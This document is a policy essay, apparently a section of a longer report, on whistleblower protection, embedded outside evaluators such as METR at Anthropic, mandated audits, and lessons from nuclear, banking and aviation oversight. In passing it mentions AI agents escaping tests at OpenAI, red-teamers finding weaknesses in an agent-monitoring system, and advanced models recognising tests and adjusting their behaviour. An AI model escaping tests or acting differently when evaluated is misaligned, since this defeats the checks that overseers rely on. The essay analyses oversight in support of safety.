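On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models, said that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) treated the warnings as serious but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

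Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon reported no particular breach. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. If he had stayed and Anthropic had fired him for his posts, none of the American laws described above would clearly have protected him, because he described a general danger and told the public rather than an authority. He would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's tolerance, as Hubinger and Marks did.

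General warnings give an investigator nothing to look into, but they can persuade legislators to act. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate.

Supporters of stronger protection disagree about whether it should cover employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect those who do so after other channels have failed, when those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advise against including this protection in American law because it would be unprecedented. They are broadly right about private companies, but in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to security on flights.

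### Equity and secrecy

Existing remedies are less useful to staff who are paid partly in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earning that amount receives half of it in equity and wins her case after a year out of work. If "back pay" means salary alone, doubling it gives her about $557,000, which only replaces what she lost. If it includes equity, she gets about $1.1 million. The case law hasn't settled whether equity counts, so both papers recommend that legislation mention it explicitly.

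Even a perfect remedy would compensate her only for retaliation. If her report delayed a profitable launch, her own shares could lose value, and no whistleblower law would make up for that. Employees with a lot of equity may therefore prefer speed to caution, as some of OpenAI's staff perhaps did when they opposed the board in 2023. Coxon had less to lose than most. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

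A reward could offset part of this incentive to stay quiet. The SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would produce a $300,000 reward, roughly what the engineer earns in equity in one year.

Labs also have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test could help a criminal repeat it, and records of chatbot conversations contain private details about users. Staff should therefore have a secure way to tell an official, rather than be barred from telling anyone. Federal trade-secret law already gives people immunity for disclosing secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer reporting a danger that breaks no law might not qualify, so a new statute should extend the immunity to her.

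### What the recipient can do

A protected report can prevent harm only if it reaches someone with the power to act. Ganz and Koch consider an agency that can act on reports as important as the protection itself, and they want its staff to be able to understand technical warnings. California's attorney general cannot order a lab to halt a test. A member of Congress who receives a report can hold a hearing. EU rules require authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to respond in substance within three months, which is far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

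In an emergency, a report is most useful if it goes to someone inside the lab with the authority to order a stop. Ganz and Koch recommend an internal channel that is independent of executives and company lawyers, preferably under the board's control. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, an engineer with a protected right to report directly to the Foundation's safety committee could have told it about the agents, if she had understood what the strange traffic meant.

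## Outside examiners with access inside the lab

An employee can report only what she notices and understands, and her shares in the lab may give her a reason to keep quiet. Outside examiners have the job of looking for problems, and their pay need not depend on the lab's success. How effective they are depends on what they are allowed to see and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

### Four kinds of examiner

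A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and reports the results. The evaluator can do this without learning how the lab makes decisions.

A compliance audit checks a company's conduct against a written standard, which may be a law or the company's own safety framework. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and gives an opinion on whether the company complied. Internal auditors do similar work but are employed by the company.

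An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. If a chart is puzzling, the evaluator can ask the engineer who made it. A government inspector might have the same access, but would be there because of a statute and work for an agency that can punish the company.

| | Model evaluation | Compliance audit | Embedded evaluator | Government inspector |
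|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's tests of a model before release | The yearly audits in Google's plan | METR's staff at Anthropic | A resident inspector at a US nuclear plant |
| What may they see? | The model, sometimes including its reasoning | Records that bear on the standard | Many internal tools and data, by agreement | Anything that bears on safety, by law |
| Who pays? | Varies; labs give METR free access and computing | Usually the company | METR's funders | The agency, mostly from fees on the industry |
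| Who may publish? | The evaluator, often after the lab's review | Often nobody; the report may stay confidential | The evaluator, after redactions | The agency |
| Can they stop a decision? | No | No | No | The agency can; an inspector alone usually cannot |

### What the labs offered in September

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier lab give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full passage. The evaluators would check that a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Anthropic promised to start without waiting for its rivals.

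Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Days earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had sent him a letter citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent audits of its agents' escapes.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

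METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

The work that METR lists at OpenAI is narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the company's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. This was useful, but it was a short job with a fixed target. More generally, OpenAI says it supports its outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". An assessor and a lab can easily disagree about accuracy, so it matters who makes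 the final decision.

Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Anthropic could indeed ask the six researchers to leave, but it could not take back what METR had already published, and METR would presumably tell people that its researchers had left. The risk to a lab's reputation gives it some reason to keep the promise, as with other voluntary commitments.

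### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest example so far began a month before the September essay, when METR set out to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

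METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8).

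Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this split was very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

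Its staff also compared Anthropic's public statements with what the company knew. Anthropic's August Risk Report had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The threshold in the company's safety policy was twice as fast. The private version of the report that METR read, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

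The public sentence may have been true, but it obscured how close the company was. Readers would have learned more from "roughly two", as METR suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may not have caused the announcement, but it would have made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying "not yet".

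METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, which concluded that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the report.

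### The evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

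Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of how a lab doubled its pace might help a careless rival do the same, which would defeat the purpose of a safety assessment. But the same information is commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and its own published estimates of the acceleration range from almost none to nearly a tripling.

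Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the rules it announced in October limit redactions to a few agreed categories. METR had started work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. A later assessment will show how much the narrower rules help. Terms had already varied from one review to the next. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of another METR review published in October, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not use that power and made no redactions.

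An earlier pilot shows that redactions can be lighter. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence about their control of AI agents. Each company chose which of its private evidence could be made public, but METR says none had editorial control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, nothing important to its conclusions was left out except a few items marked in the text.

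Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in November but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. That is a fair view of a voluntary arrangement. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, because a subpoena does not depend on the company's goodwill.

Voluntary access has therefore achieved more than a sceptic might expect. METR saw figures that no American regulator has a routine right to see, and used them to correct Anthropic in public. But Anthropic volunteered, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen at a lab that didn't want scrutiny. Such a lab could refuse access or invite an evaluator with lower standards. METR also needs labs to invite it back, so it has reason to avoid quarrels with them even though it takes no fees from them.

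Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR's published criticisms are decent evidence against outright capture, but they cannot rule out that friendly relations led it to soften other criticisms.

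### Inspectors who do not need an invitation

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are an even closer comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two at each site. Its rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors must generally move to another site after seven years.

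Nuclear inspectors have had "employee-like access" for decades, except that the plant cannot withdraw it. An inspector who finds a serious danger reports it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down at once.

Even so, the system has failed badly. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors worked at the plant while the damage grew. The Commission had suspected that reactors like this one might have cracks and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February. The Commission's inspector general later found that it had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

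Bank examiners have similar legal powers. They can look into all of a national bank's affairs, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when one of the bank's offices lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left the office's trading losses out of routine reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up when other reports stopped arriving.

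Supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which criticised the Fed's supervisors for not forcing the bank to fix the problems sooner.

JPMorgan's examiners lacked information the bank should have given them, while Silicon Valley Bank's had the information but acted too slowly. Giving METR a legal right of entry would make it harder for a lab to hide things, but would not by itself prevent slow responses, because METR would still have no one to report to who could stop the lab's work.

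An arrangement that starts as voluntary could be strengthened later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks being supervised, and that statutes made it binding only afterwards.

### Boeing's own staff as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, checking designs on its behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the people who know a design best usually work for the manufacturer, as many did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

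Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change before the aircraft entered service.

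An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. In a harsher report in September 2020, the House transportation committee described a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff decided not to present MCAS as a new function, since doing so might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of such employees reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

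The case shows what happens when company employees are the regulator's main source of information. It does not prove that they can never do public work, since delegation had coincided with an excellent safety record at American airlines for years. In an AI lab, the nearest equivalent would be a safety officer who certified a model for the government while hoping for a promotion from the lab. An evaluator who works inside the lab but has another employer is better placed to object.

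An independent examiner who had reviewed only the first design of MCAS would have missed the later change to it. A lab's models and permissions change far more often than an aircraft's controls, so a lab should have to tell its examiners about every significant change to something they have reviewed.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Both rules would suit a lab whose staff certify anything for a regulator.

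### Laws that require an audit

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Ziosi and co-authors describe the state's framework as inspired by California's SB 53, which left out this independent check. Requiring an audit does not automatically set a standard of safety, since a lab that follows its own weak framework will still pass an audit against it.

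At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would require labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI supported this bipartisan House proposal. The act would make the September offer mandatory, including for labs that never made it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

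### Few auditors and no agreed test

AI auditors have much less to check a system against than accountants, who can compare a company's books with detailed, shared rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that existing audit tools tend to cover individual stages of a system's life rather than all of it. They also warn that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so an evaluation can understate the risk in the systems that most need checking.

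If a law required a lab to take extra precautions once AI had doubled its pace of research, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 means an auditor could pass or fail Anthropic on the same data by choosing a different method. Legislators could reduce this problem by asking auditors to check more easily settled questions, such as whether the monitors were running and whether the lab disclosed the full range of its own estimates. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

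Qualified people are scarce too. METR has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Big consultancies could fill the gap, but many sell AI services. Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, and Accenture is probably large enough not to. American rules for financial auditors are stricter and generally forbid direct business relationships with a client.

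### Secrets, capture and cost

Labs worry that examiners will leak trade secrets or that hackers will steal them from the examiners. The second worry has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully in May to reach internal data through a system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping examiners on the lab's premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with METR, avoids much of this risk because the most sensitive files never have to leave the lab.

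A law could also require an evaluator to send its full report to a government agency in confidence, while the public gets the redacted version. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authority. If METR thought that Anthropic had redacted a passage merely because it was embarrassing, a judge could read it in private and decide whether the redaction was justified.

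Capture is harder to prevent, because examiners who work alongside a lab's staff for years will make friends there and may want jobs there. Rotating examiners between labs helps, and so does a waiting period before they can work for a lab they examined. Senior federal bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they recently supervised. Both remedies make the shortage worse. An examiner may need months to understand a lab's systems, and there are only a few labs to rotate between, so rotating every three or four years would make more sense than every year.

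Pooled funding removes a lab's power to reward a lenient examiner. Every lab above a certain size would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the examiners and pay them from it. The nuclear and national bank regulators already raise most of their money from the industries they supervise, without letting a plant or bank pick its inspector. METR has instead turned to donors, raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on labs. But a safeguard for a whole industry should not rely on donors' continued interest.

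Companies of this size can afford outside examiners. Twenty examiners at each of five labs, all paid the $557,000 a year that a typical Anthropic engineer reportedly earns, would cost about $56 million a year. The demand on staff time is a more serious concern, because the people who can answer an examiner's questions are often the ones trying to fix the problem. It would be sensible to let a lab postpone routine questions during an emergency, but not to let it postpone access to the logs.

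The most important addition would be a duty to report to an authority. Amodei's proposal has evaluators "report incidents", but the passage does not specify to whom. American securities law has a more precise rule for financial auditors. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers will not correct must tell the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must inform the Commission directly.

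Auditors have rarely made such reports, perhaps because the threat is enough or because they do not want to lose the client. An embedded evaluator paid from a pooled fund would have less to lose by reporting. If a lab lost control of its agents in a test, the evaluator could be required to notify the state within 24 hours, whatever the lab thought of the incident. California's Office of Emergency Services could receive that notice today, but it would have no power to order the lab to stop the test.
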